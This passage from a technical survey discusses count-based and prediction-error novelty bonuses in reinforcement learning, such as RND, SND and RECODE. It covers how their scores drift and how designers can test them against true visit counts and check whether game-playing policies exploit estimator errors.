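Replay is a simpler remedy. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) stores past states with their target outputs and trains the predictor on batches drawn from that memory. The stored outputs stay correct because the target is fixed. If the encoder or target changes during training, they go out of date, and the designer has to store frames and recompute their features instead.

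Recent work mostly concerns the side effects of such protection. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) found that holding old representations in place during replay reduced drift but made later tasks harder to learn. Their networks weren't novelty estimators, but if the result carries over, a protected estimator would be slow to lower its score in new rooms, which is another form of false novelty. Diaz-Bone and colleagues guard against this by regularizing their exploration networks to preserve plasticity, the ability to keep learning. They report that this was important for reliable exploration, but that finding doesn't show how far old scores rose.

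### Comparing four kinds of features

Burda and colleagues compared feature spaces by training agents on a bonus alone, without the game's reward or any signal that an episode had ended. The bonus was the error in predicting the next frame's features from the current frame and action. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents. The whole study used 54 environments, including 48 Atari games.

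"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (Burda et al., 2018) lists three desirable properties of features. They should be compact (few numbers, without irrelevant detail), sufficient (nothing important missing) and stable (the same frame always gets the same features).

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
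| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct frames | No | Yes | Yes |

They argue for stable features because agents learn poorly from a reward that keeps changing. The prediction model has to change for the bonus to fade, but changes in the features make the reward shift further for no benefit. They also argue that the prediction model learns more easily when its target stays fixed.

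Pixel features did badly on all eight Atari games tested and on Super Mario Bros. The autoencoder did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and was somewhat unstable, so it was dropped. Across the 48 Atari games, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of games, or about 26 of 48, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

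Learned features transferred better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Agents trained on the first level learned the second faster than agents starting from scratch, with either kind of feature. When the new level had a night-time color scheme, only the learned inverse-dynamics features helped. In a 3D maze with nine rooms and one reward at the end, agents with either bonus typically learned to reach the goal, while an agent without a bonus never did. Adding a television whose channel the agent could change at random drastically slowed learning with both bonuses.

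These results don't isolate the effect of stability, because the feature spaces also differ in what they contain. Pixels are perfectly stable and did worst, while inverse-dynamics features change during training and did at least as well as random ones. A fair test would compare a frozen copy of a learned encoder with one that is still training. Saade and colleagues later ran a similar comparison.

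### Training the target on purpose

*Self-supervised network distillation* (SND) deliberately trains RND's target instead of keeping it fixed. One reason is the vanishing bonus described earlier. The other is that a random target separates different rooms well but gives very similar outputs for frames within a room. SND trains the target to spread frames apart, so the predictor can't match it across a whole room after learning only a few frames.

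SND has three versions. SND-V trains for similar outputs on two altered copies of the same frame and different outputs on different frames. SND-STD makes the outputs for consecutive frames more alike than those for randomly paired frames. SND-VIC also makes the outputs for consecutive frames similar, while keeping outputs varied and uncorrelated. The paper tested all three on six Atari games and four games from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, usually with nine runs each. The agent received one point for each increase in the game's score.

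| Game | No bonus | RND | SND-V | SND-STD | SND-VIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 5.33 | 8.87 | 7.76 | 8.45 |
| Gravitar | 1.19 | 6.63 | 4.73 | 5.89 | 10.05 |
| Venture | 0 | 11.18 | 9.71 | 9.54 | 11.36 |
| Solaris | 8.08 | 3.84 | 3.96 | 11.61 | 10.85 |
| Coinrun | 0 | 0.25 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 2.55 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SND-VIC matched or beat RND in all ten games. The other two did worse than RND in Gravitar and Venture, so training the target doesn't always help.

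A separate test used 2,700 frames from an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge. Each estimator trained only on frames up to a certain point and then scored earlier and later ones. RND's scores went to zero, even on frames it hadn't seen. SND's scores stayed well above zero and were much higher for unseen frames than for seen ones. The paper groups all past frames together, so the test doesn't show whether an early frame's score rises again as the target changes.

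Training the target keeps the bonus from fading in two ways. It spreads frames apart, which makes real differences between them visible, as intended. It also keeps changing the outputs the predictor has to match, which gives every frame some bonus, including those the agent has seen thousands of times. A designer can separate the two effects by freezing a copy of the trained target and continuing to train the predictor against it on the same frames. If the bonus for familiar frames then falls, the part that disappears probably came from the changing target.

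Without penalties on their size, the target's outputs in SND-STD began to grow exponentially during training. In a stored-frame log, the vectors would get longer and all scores would rise together. In Pitfall, SND agents explored several rooms, but creatures that blinked and moved at random kept the bonus high, and no agent scored. Spreading similar frames apart makes this kind of false novelty more likely. In Venture, SND agents kept re-entering one room to collect the same points, but those points came from the game, so this isn't evidence that they exploited the bonus.

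The Fourier features that Jeong and colleagues use in place of RND's random target don't train, which avoids the chase.

### Counting with codes that change

Feature drift affects counts too, because a count is only useful if the same state keeps the same label. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) trained an autoencoder with a middle layer of 256 units whose values lie between 0 and 1. They rounded each value to get a 256-bit code, compressed it to 64 bits with SimHash, which uses random projections, and counted how often each short code occurred.

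If training moves one unit from 0.51 to 0.49, its bit flips. A frame the agent has already visited may then get a code with a count of zero and earn the full bonus. The opposite error, false familiarity, can occur when an unvisited frame gets an old code and inherits its count.

Tang and colleagues limited the damage in several ways:

- They added a loss that pushes each unit toward 0 or 1. Otherwise a unit that the autoencoder doesn't use for some frame could hover around one half and flip repeatedly.
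- They added random noise to the units during training, so the autoencoder had to give different frames clearly different values.
- They trained the autoencoder only on every third iteration.
- They shortened the codes, which lets some flipped bits go unnoticed.

The last measure is weaker than it looks. If about half of the 256 bits are 1, flipping one bit changes each compressed bit with a probability of about 2.8%, so the chance that at least one of 64 compressed bits changes is about 84%. Using 16 compressed bits would reduce that chance to 37%, but many more places would share a code.

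In #Exploration, learned codes had the best results of the three hashing methods in Freeway, Frostbite and Solaris. A fixed, hand-designed summary of the screen did better in Gravitar, Venture and Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 238 and the learned codes scored 75. The paper doesn't report how often the codes changed, so it's unclear how much drift affected the scores. A designer can measure drift as the share of stored frames whose code differs from the previous check.

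Saade and colleagues' RECODE counts clusters instead of exact codes. For Atari games, its memory holds 50,000 points in feature space, each with a count. The visit count for a new frame is a weighted sum of the nearby points' counts. If the frame is far from every point, RECODE sometimes replaces a rarely used point with it. Otherwise, RECODE moves the nearest point slightly toward the frame and adds 1 to that point's count.

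Suppose drift in the encoder moves a room's features away from a point in this memory that has a count of 500. The room now looks new, while the old point matches no frame but is unlikely to be removed because its count is so high. RECODE therefore multiplies every count by 0.999 at each step, so the counts of abandoned points shrink and those points become easy to replace. It also adjusts the distance treated as "nearby" and shares one memory among all parallel games, so features have less time to drift between updates to a point.

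The experiments support this explanation. When the encoder trained alongside the agent, removing the discount clearly hurt performance, especially in Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. When Saade and colleagues froze an encoder after 400 million frames and trained a new agent with it, the new agent did about as well without the discount as with it. It could also score much higher than the original agent had at 400 million frames, although part of that gain may come from starting with a good encoder.

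The same discount factor of 0.999 ruined the counting agent in MultiRoom-N6. RECODE may avoid this because each nearby point contributes its count plus 1, so a point whose count has decayed to nearly zero still keeps its place from looking completely new. Most points in RECODE's memory were far older than one episode. If the features aren't drifting, a discount discards useful counts for no benefit.

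### Whether the policy causes the drift

The policy determines which frames the estimator and encoder train on, so it affects how both change. In Hwang and colleagues' grid, the agent always moved at random, and changing only the episode length was enough to change whether the starting square's score fell or rose. This shows that the order of the data can cause forgetting in a small network. The same effect may explain the result in a real game, Jamesbond, because a better policy survives longer and reaches new scenery, but this is a conjecture.

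Forgetting could also keep a policy moving back and forth between rooms A and B, as in the earlier example, but none of these experiments showed such a cycle.

A policy is even less likely to learn to leave A in order to make A look new again. To learn that, the algorithm would have to credit the later bonus at A to the earlier decision to leave. SND discounts future bonuses by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a bonus 128 steps later counts for 28% of its value and one 1,000 steps later for 0.004%. Forgetting over millions of frames is therefore far too slow for the policy to learn this, though forgetting within a few updates might be fast enough.

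A designer can check whether the order of the policy's data is raising a stored frame's novelty score by training a second copy of the estimator on the same frames in shuffled order. The copy's scores don't affect the policy. If the frame's score rises in the original but not in the copy, the order of the data caused the rise. If it rises in both, the cause is more likely a lack of capacity, a moving target or changing whitening statistics.

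## Testing the estimator against true visit counts

A log of stored frames shows when a score changes, but not whether the score was correct. Checking that requires an environment with true visit counts. The environment should draw its images from a short description of the state, such as a character's position and the items it carries. A few lines of code can then count how often each description occurs, while the estimator receives only the images.

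### Running the comparison

1. Choose the environment and decide which differences make two states distinct. Do this before looking at any scores, because every later number depends on it.
2. Collect the frames once, with a policy that doesn't depend on any estimator under test. Train each estimator on the same frames in the same order.
3. Log the true count N of every state at several points during training.
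4. At each of those points, draw a frame of every state, including states the agent hasn't reached. Score these frames without training the estimator or updating its running statistics.
5. Plot each state's score against 1/√N. For an unvisited state, use 1, the bonus the agent would receive on arriving.
6. Sort the states by error and look at the frames behind the twenty largest errors in each direction. If most of the overrated frames contain the same moving object, that object is the likely cause.

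A score without a natural unit, such as RND's, needs rescaling before step 5. One constant for all states is enough, such as the one that makes the typical score match the typical 1/√N. A separate constant for each group of states would hide the errors the test is meant to find.

The reference curve also has to match what the estimator computes. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that should equal 1/N, up to a constant. If that constant is 1, a perfect version would give 0.04 after 25 visits, which looks wrong next to 1/√25 = 0.2. Plotting score against N with both axes on a log scale distinguishes the two, because 1/√N becomes a line with slope −0.5 and 1/N a line with slope −1. Ostrovski and colleagues note that pseudo-counts should grow roughly in proportion to true counts under certain assumptions. If they do, the plot in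 step 5 shows a straight line through the origin, although it may be too steep or too shallow.

### What to record

An estimator can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about the few states a policy would seek out. Suppose an agent has visited 1,000 states: 900 of them 100 times each, 90 of them 16 times each, and 10 of them once. The ideal bonuses are 0.1, 0.25 and 1. One hypothetical estimator misses every ideal bonus by 0.1, too high for half of each group and too low for the other half. Another is exactly right about 992 states but gives 1.2 to eight of the states with 100 visits, perhaps because they contain animated water.

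| Measure | Noisy estimator | Mostly exact estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| Average squared error | 0.0100 | 0.0097 |
| Rank correlation with 1/√N | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of scores at 100 visits | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Largest overestimate | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| States visited once among the ten highest scores | 10 | 2 |

The mostly exact estimator does better on both averages and on rank correlation, which measures how well the scores rank the states. But eight of its ten highest scores go to states the agent has already seen 100 times, and a policy trained on it would get the most reward for visiting those states. The noisy estimator gives its ten highest scores to the ten rare states.

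The standard deviation of scores at equal count doesn't distinguish the two estimators here. The 99th percentile wouldn't reveal the problem either, because eight states out of 900 are fewer than 1%. So it's worth recording the largest score at each count as well.

Spread in the scores of states with the same count is still useful, because it can reveal that something other than the count determines the score. Lobel and colleagues trained a version of their network to output zero for every state, so that only a fixed random network made new states score high. States the agent had visited exactly once split into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one. The average score of all these states would have fallen between the clusters. Lobel and colleagues suggest that the agent had visited the low-scoring states longer ago, so the network had already been trained on them. Coloring each point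 by the time since the last visit would test this explanation.

The log should also include the raw novelty scores. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that novelty rescaled with statistics from the current batch can still rank episodes even as they become more alike and cover less. A rank correlation would stay high during that decline.

### Three estimators in a visual grid

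Lobel and colleagues compared RND, PixelCNN and their own coin-flip counting, which trains a network on random labels so that the size of its output approaches 1/√N. Their environment, Visual Gridworld, is a 42 by 42 grid, which the estimators receive as 84 by 84 pixel images. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the top right corner within 150 steps. The shortest route takes 82 steps if the agent can't move diagonally. The program logged the agent's true position, and the researchers compared the scores after 100,000 interactions. That is more than 650 episodes from the same corner, so the true visit counts range from hundreds near the start to a handful far away.

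- **Coin-flip counting** predicted the 1/√N bonus with high accuracy.
- **PixelCNN** got the overall size of the bonus wrong. It also gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, where the true bonuses are 1 and 0.2.
- **RND** followed the counts better than PixelCNN, but states with the same count received very different scores. At high counts its bonus fell faster than 1/√N.

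The flatness of PixelCNN's bonus is a more serious error than its overall size. A designer can correct the size by multiplying the bonus by a constant, but that doesn't make a state with one visit more attractive than a state with 25. The settings may be partly responsible, since Lobel and colleagues trained PixelCNN at a tenth of the learning rate that worked best for Ostrovski and colleagues. A pseudo-count depends on how fast the density model learns, so the plot is better evidence about this PixelCNN than about pseudo-counts in general.

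RND's steep fall fits the kernel formula for repeated visits, in which the score eventually shrinks as 1/N² instead of 1/√N. The wide spread in scores matters more for exploitation, because the policy can gain the most from the highest scores at a given count.

The errors didn't always hurt the agent's performance. In the same grid, agents using RND and coin-flip counting did about equally well, and both beat the agent using PixelCNN, over ten runs each. Lobel and colleagues explain that the 1/√N bonus is designed for environments with randomness, which this grid lacks. When they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, coin-flip counting gained a larger advantage over RND. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods performed similarly. So an agent doesn't need accurate counts to explore a simple task well, and having them may not improve its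 play in a hard one.

### The same test with one policy

If each agent follows its own bonus, each estimator trains on different frames, and one might look accurate only because its policy stayed in places where visits are easy to count. The Gridworld comparison probably had this problem. Lobel and colleagues regarded the policy as a confounder, so in a second test they had a random policy collect all the data and trained only the estimators, with one training step per interaction.

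The environment was an image-based version of Taxi, a game in which the agent drives around a grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. Over 200,000 interactions, the random policy reached about 900 distinct states on a 5 by 5 grid and about 6,500 on a 10 by 10 grid, an average of roughly 220 and 30 visits per state. As in Gridworld, coin-flip counting was more accurate than PixelCNN and RND on both Taxi grids. All three estimators received the same kind of data, so differences between policies can't explain the ranking.

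When the passenger was in the taxi, the program shaded the taxi differently and drew a black border around the whole image, which made these states easy to tell apart from the others. A border changes many pixels at once, so an estimator could pass this test and still fail to detect a new line of text in a dialogue box.

### Known counts without an environment

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used an even simpler test that involves no policy. Its dataset has 100 categories, and the number of copies of each category is proportional to its label, so the true counts are known. Scores from the paper's own method, distributional RND, correlated more strongly with these counts than RND's scores did.

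Another test measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of scores and the distribution of 1/√n, where n is the true visit count. Over 100 randomly chosen datasets, the divergence averaged 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for distributional RND, with variation of about 0.04 for each. The difference between the averages is about the size of that variation, so the ranking could change from one dataset to the next.

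The divergence compares each state's share of the total, so an estimator whose scores are all ten times too large still gets a perfect result. Like the averages, it can also rate an estimator well despite a few bad errors. For the 1,000 invented states, it is 0.11 for the mostly exact estimator, which has eight bad errors, and 0.52 for the noisy one. In the 100-category dataset, each category is a list of 99 zeros and a single 1, so all categories are equally similar and the test can't show which new observations an estimator would mistake for old ones.

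Yang and colleagues add a check that needs no visit counts. They score frames before any training, when no frame is familiar and the scores should be equal. RND's scores diverged from the uniform distribution by 0.038, and distributional RND's by 0.007. For a linear network, they prove that the expected starting score is proportional to the squared length of the input, which is the contrast effect derived earlier for RND. The check takes minutes on stored frames, and a large difference between dark and bright rooms at that stage can't come from visits.

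### A test for observations the agent hasn't seen

Counts compare states the agent has visited. For the rest, the designer can use the condition that Jeong and colleagues set for a sound novelty score, which they call coverage-based residual separation. It begins with the distance from an observation x to the nearest observation in the training data, written ρ(x). The estimator passes if there are two distances, r_in < r_out, and two score thresholds, ε < γ, such that

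- if ρ(x) ≤ r_in, the score of x is at most ε, and
- if ρ(x) ≥ r_out, the score of x is at least γ.

Observations between the two distances can have any score. For a finite set of test frames, the condition means that every covered frame must score lower than every uncovered frame.

Suppose r_in is 1 and r_out is 3, the covered frames score between 0.01 and 0.06, and the uncovered frames score between 0.04 and 0.9. The estimator fails because some covered frames score higher than some uncovered ones, so no pair of thresholds can separate the two groups. Standard RND failed this way on the circle of points described earlier.

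A single frame is enough to fail the test, so it helps to record how many uncovered frames score below the highest-scoring covered one. Failing on 3 frames out of 200 is a different problem from failing on 150. The designer should also fix both distances in advance, because the definition only requires that some pair exists, and any estimator could pass if r_out were set so large that no test frame lay beyond it. Jeong and colleagues present the criterion as a diagnostic, not a guarantee.

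The result also depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose that in a Game Boy game a new line of dialogue changes 60 pixels, while animated water and flowers change 300. If the designer measures distance by the number of changed pixels and sets r_in to 100 and r_out to 250, the new dialogue counts as covered and should score low, while a new arrangement of the water and flowers counts as uncovered and should score high. An estimator that gives these scores passes the test, even though both scores are mistakes. It would fail in both cases if the distance depended on the character's position and the text on screen instead.

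The separation test and the count comparison can also disagree. A frame the agent has seen once is at distance zero from the data, so the separation test requires it to score below ε, although its true bonus is 1. A frame with 10,000 visits is also at distance zero, so the separation test can't detect PixelCNN's flat bonus. The count comparison is the right test for visited states, and the separation test for unvisited ones.

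### Where a good result can mislead

A test that covers only visited states can miss false familiarity. When Lobel and colleagues measured which parts of their method improved accuracy, they averaged the error over states the agent had visited. An estimator that gave every unvisited state a bonus of zero could score perfectly on that average. In a small grid, drawing frames of all the states, as in step 4, avoids this problem. In a larger environment, the designer can close a door to keep the agent out of some rooms, then test the estimator on frames from those rooms.

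A low novelty score for a room behind a door isn't always an error, because pseudo-counts are meant to let similar states share a count. The designer has to decide whether the room is different enough to get the full bonus.

Small grids also test an unusual skill, telling apart images that are almost identical. Each cell of Visual Gridworld takes up 2 by 2 pixels, so if only the agent moves, two frames differ in at most eight of their 7,056 pixels. In a richer game, the estimator also has to treat some images as the same even when hundreds of pixels differ. A designer can add that difficulty by drawing moving water or a running clock into the grid without adding it to the counted state. Comparing scores with and without the distraction shows its effect, much as the MNIST experiment did with images of digits.

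In a full game, the designer has to choose what to count. Outside small tables, most states are visited at most once, as Burda and colleagues note, so if the designer counted exact states, nearly all the points in the plot would lie on one vertical line. The designer could instead count visits to each combination of room and rough character position, read from the game's memory. Repeating the comparison with a finer and a coarser grouping can show whether the ranking depends mostly on the grouping, as it would if an estimator came first under one and last under the other.

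Even the true visit count can be a poor guide. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. If it chooses inspection, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays blank. If it chooses play, the display keeps showing random digits and colors, which follow a rule the agent already knows, but never shows whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

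The agent can see four possible observations and receives a bonus of exactly 1/√N each time it sees one, where N is the number of times it has seen that observation, including the current sighting. An agent that inspects sees the blank observation almost all the time, so its bonus over a long run of T steps totals about 2√T. An agent that plays spreads its sightings over all four observations and can collect about 3.7√T. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total bonus skips the inspection. Even an estimator that reproduced these counts perfectly would therefore give a larger bonus to the less informative choice.

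The example is artificial, but a designer can check for the same problem in a test environment by training one agent on the true-count bonus. If that agent spends its time on a clock, a flickering light or other variation irrelevant to the task, the designer should change the definition of a state before comparing any estimator with the true counts.

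## Telling whether the policy is exploiting the errors

Comparing a novelty estimator's scores with true visit counts shows where the estimator is wrong, but not whether the policy exploits those errors. In Lobel and colleagues' visual grid, RND gave very different scores to states with the same count, yet the RND agent reached the goal about as well as the agent with nearly perfect counts.

A policy may not exploit an error for several reasons. It may never reach the overrated place, or the predictor may correct the score before the policy has learned the way there. The game's own reward may be larger than the false bonus. The policy may also visit the place only because it lies on the route to somewhere new, in which case an agent with a perfect bonus would visit it just as often.

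### Comparing visits with a count-rewarded policy

A policy exploits the estimator's errors if it visits overrated states more often than a policy rewarded using true counts would. The direct test is to train that second policy with the same environment, learning algorithm and number of steps, but with a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the state's true visit count. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* describes inverse counts as a suitable objective for exploratory agents because they measure a state's novelty.

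1. List the overrated places before training either policy, using the errors from the count comparison.
2. Scale the two bonuses so that they have the same average size early in training. Otherwise one policy may simply care more about its bonus relative to the game's reward.
3. Train at least five runs of each policy with different random seeds.
4. For each tenth of training, record the share of steps each run spends in the listed places.

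Suppose the five RND runs spend 35, 48, 52, 61 and 64% of their steps in the listed places, and the five count-based runs spend 18, 20, 22, 25 and 30%. The averages are 52% and 23%, and every RND run is above every count-based run. Only one of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five puts the five highest shares in the RND group, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the gap shrinks from 40 points in the first tenth of training to 2 points in the last tenth, that means the policy exploited an error until the predictor corrected it. If the gap grows, the error is probably one of the lasting kinds.

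The gap doesn't prove that the listed errors caused the extra visits, because the two policies also differ everywhere else. To check, the designer can train a third policy on the RND bonus, but replace the score in the listed places with the scaled 1/√N. If the third policy's share of visits to those places falls to about 23%, the errors there were responsible. If it stays near 52%, the policy goes there for some other reason.

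### Freezing the estimator

Visits show what one policy did, not which errors it could have used. To find those, the designer saves the estimator, stops training it and treats its scores as a fixed reward. In a small environment, a standard procedure called value iteration then finds the best possible policy. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

V(s) = max over actions of [b(s′) + γV(s′)]

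where s′ is the state the action leads to, b is the frozen bonus and γ is the discount factor, which makes later bonuses count for less. Once the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum.

A frozen bonus never fades, so the best policy usually goes to a high-scoring place and stays there. It would do the same with frozen true counts. The designer should therefore check how often the agent has already visited that place. If the score there is 0.5 and the agent has visited 400 times, the true bonus is 0.05 and nine-tenths of the score is error. If the agent has visited only once, the policy is going somewhere sensible.

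Because of discounting, a moderate error near the start can also be worth more than a larger true bonus far away. With γ = 0.99, collecting a false bonus of 0.4 forever beside the start is worth 0.4/0.01 = 40. Collecting a true bonus of 1.0 forever is worth only about 37 if it lies 100 steps away.

| Where the frozen bonus leads | What the trained policy does | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A place with many visits | Goes there more than the count-rewarded policy | It exploits the error |
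| A place with many visits | Goes elsewhere | The error is exploitable, but this policy hasn't exploited it |
| A place with few visits | Lingers in familiar places | Slow learning or the game's reward is a better explanation |

Value iteration needs a list of all states, which isn't available for a full game. The designer can instead train a new policy from scratch on the frozen scores. If the new policy settles in a familiar place, the error is exploitable. The error may still be exploitable if the policy settles elsewhere, because training may have missed the familiar place.

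### Training a fresh predictor

The designer next needs to find out why the preferred frames score high. For RND, the designer collects perhaps 20,000 frames from the suspect place and holds back a fifth of them. The designer then trains a new predictor on the rest until its error levels off, using the same target and saved whitening statistics. As a control, the designer repeats this with frames from an equally visited place that scores correctly.

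Suppose the control place scores 0.02 and the suspect place scores 0.40 in the original run. These invented results would point to different causes:

| Fresh predictor's error on its training frames | Its error on held-back frames | Cause of the 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | Too little training, or forgetting |
| 0.35 | 0.36 | The network cannot fit these frames |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | New frames keep differing from old ones |

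If the fresh predictor can't fit its own training frames, the designer should try a larger one. If the error then falls, the smaller predictor lacked the capacity to fit them, and if it stays high, the problem is probably in the training.

If only the held-back frames score high, the designer should repeat the test with ten times as many frames. If the error on the held-back frames drops from 0.38 to 0.10, the place has a limited variety of frames, and more visits would eventually correct the bonus. If the error stays at 0.38, the place behaves like television static, and more visits would not correct the bonus.

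Estimators that predict the next frame need a different check for randomness. Many game emulators can save and restore an exact state, so the designer can restore the same state 100 times, take the same action with a different random seed each time, and measure the variance of the resulting features. No predictor can have an average squared error below that variance, so only the part of the score above it can come from too little training or a predictor that can't fit the dynamics.

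### Does the policy follow the bonus at all?

Mahankali and colleagues, in an undated preprint whose newest references are from 2023, applied the freezing test to the RND agent in the small grid described earlier. The agent moved 0.2 units at a time on a square map 10 units wide, so it could occupy roughly 2,500 positions. It observed only its coordinates, started in the top right corner and had 1,000 steps per episode. It was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Burda and colleagues also used.

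The bonus rose again in several places. Near the bottom middle of the map it was about 0.05 in episode 20 and about 0.1 in episode 30, by then the highest value anywhere. The predictor's limited capacity to retain what it had learned can't be the whole explanation, because the bonus still rose in one region after the researchers increased the predictor's outputs from 4 to 256 and gave it more and wider layers.

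A policy that acts at random sees the same mix of frames throughout training, so the novelty bonus it collects should only fall. In most of the 13 Atari games tested, it didn't fall steadily. Changes in the whitening statistics could account for some of that.

Their comparison of the trained agent with a random policy covered six points in the grid run. These are the average bonuses per episode under each frozen estimator, over 100 episodes:

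| Episode | Trained agent | Random policy | Agent's bonus divided by random policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 218.77 | 41.01 | 5.33 |
| 15 | 14.71 | 27.34 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 21.50 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 1.36 | 12.03 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 10.64 | 0.02 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 5.95 | 0.04 |

The trained agent might have lost to the random policy because its actions had become too predictable. To test this, the researchers varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly the policy is rewarded for random actions, from 0.001 to 1. The random policy was still ahead in 19 of 24 comparisons. They conclude that RND neither measures novelty accurately nor trains policies that maximize its bonus.

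The results in the table have another possible explanation. Even an accurate bonus would decrease in the places the agent visits most, so a random policy would do better by wandering into places the agent has neglected.

Suppose an agent stays on a route where every place has 10,000 visits, while places off the route have 100 each. The true bonuses are 0.01 on the route and 0.1 off it. Over 1,000 steps the agent collects a total bonus of 10, and a random policy that spends half its time off the route collects 55. The random policy collects over five times as much even though the estimator makes no errors.

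The early numbers support this second reading. Between episodes 10 and 15, the trained agent's bonus fell by 93% and the random policy's by only 33%, as one would expect if the predictor had been training mostly on the agent's route. The reading explains the later rows less well. From episode 20 to 35, the random policy kept finding bonus that the agent could have collected but didn't. An agent that followed the bonus closely would have gone to collect it. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the agent caught up in episodes 20 and 30, then fell behind again.

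Both explanations probably hold, and a simple extension of the experiment would show how much each contributes. The designer would save the policy and the estimator after every update, then score each policy under the estimator from the previous update. If policy 15 collects more bonus than policy 14 under estimator 14, the learning algorithm followed the bonus and the estimator's training then removed it. If policy 15 collects no more, the learning algorithm failed to follow the bonus. Running the random-policy comparison on an agent with true counts would also show how often a random policy outscores the agent's policy when the bonus is accurate.

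The table gives some evidence about exploitation in this run. If the bonus is a plain sum over 1,000 steps, the agent's 0.62 in episode 20 is about 0.0006 per step. A policy that stayed where the estimator had an error of 0.05 that training couldn't remove would have collected 50. So the agent was not exploiting a lasting error in episode 20, although the estimator had errors elsewhere on the map.

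### Random rewards as a control

If policies barely maximize the RND bonus, its benefits need another explanation. Mahankali and colleagues proposed that any disturbance of the reward that depends on the state pushes the agent to explore, whether or not it measures novelty. They tested this with rewards from an untrained network Φ, which assigns an arbitrary number to each frame. Moving from frame s to frame s′ earned

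γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and every five training iterations the last layer of Φ received new random weights.

When rewards of this form are summed with discounting along an endless path, every Φ value except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting frame remains, which is the same for every policy, so a fixed Φ can't change which policy is best. An agent that stands still also receives almost nothing, only −0.01Φ(s) per step with γ = 0.99.

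The test covered 13 Atari games in which RND had clearly beaten plain PPO in earlier results, with five runs per game. On a scale where PPO scores 0 and RND scores 1, random rewards averaged 0.73 over the middle half of the 65 runs (the interquartile mean), so they kept about 73% of RND's gain over PPO.

| Game | PPO | RND | Random rewards | Share of RND's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 104.5 | 1,370 | 1,393 | 1.02 |
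| Frostbite | 1,080 | 1,740 | 2,341 | 1.91 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.1 | 2,496 | 546 | 0.22 |
| Road Runner | 46,687 | 59,545 | 36,377 | −0.80 |

Random rewards beat RND in seven of the 13 games. Without the periodic resets, the overall score fell to 0.37, and pure noise that did not depend on the state scored −0.15, worse than no bonus.

The 73% is weaker evidence about exploration than it looks. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a classification of Atari games by exploration difficulty, and only two of the 13 games, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, are in its group of hard games with rare rewards. Random rewards matched RND in one and kept 22% of the gain in the other. The team also tuned its random rewards on Venture but took RND's settings from earlier work.

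The preprint's summary also slightly understates RND's advantage over random rewards. A run with random rewards had a 41% chance of beating an RND run, give or take 5 points. The whole interval lies below 50%, so the results modestly favor RND, although Mahankali and colleagues conclude that it has no significant advantage.

A further variant bears more directly on exploitation. It put RND's score into the same difference form, so that the agent was rewarded for moving from a low-scoring frame to a high-scoring one and got almost nothing for staying. On the 13 games, this variant kept only 65% of RND's gain. But on eight other games, where plain PPO beat RND, it did better than PPO in six. In Gopher, PPO scored 6,047, RND 2,902 and the variant 13,654. In Elevator Action, PPO scored 47,700, RND 11,289 and the variant 43,514.

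That pattern is consistent with the ordinary RND bonus drawing agents away from the game, and with agents returning once the reward for staying was removed. It doesn't prove exploitation, because an accurate bonus can also distract an agent, and nobody counted the agents' visits to each place.

A designer can use the random rewards as a control when comparing visits. If agents with random rewards spend as much time beside the animated water as RND agents do, RND's errors are probably not what keeps the RND agents there. A higher game score with RND doesn't show that the policy used the novelty estimates unless the score is also higher than with random rewards.

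The group later turned the idea into a full method in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The method draws a new random vector at the start of each episode, rewards the agent according to how well each frame's features line up with it, and gives the vector to the policy as an extra input. Across 57 Atari games, it had a higher overall score than PPO and RND. RND had a less than even chance of beating PPO, though the group notes that its choice of network may have contributed to this. The new method didn't help on Montezuma's Revenge, even with 200 million frames.

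The same paper gives some evidence that RND helps exploration. In a grid of four rooms with no task reward, PPO stayed mostly in the starting room over 2.5 million steps, while RND often reached the others. The RND bonus can evidently make a policy explore more widely even if the policy is far from maximizing the bonus.

### Whether success on one game carries over

Researchers also usually tune novelty bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested whether success on that game predicts success on others, and the 2021 paper extends the benchmark to 60 games.

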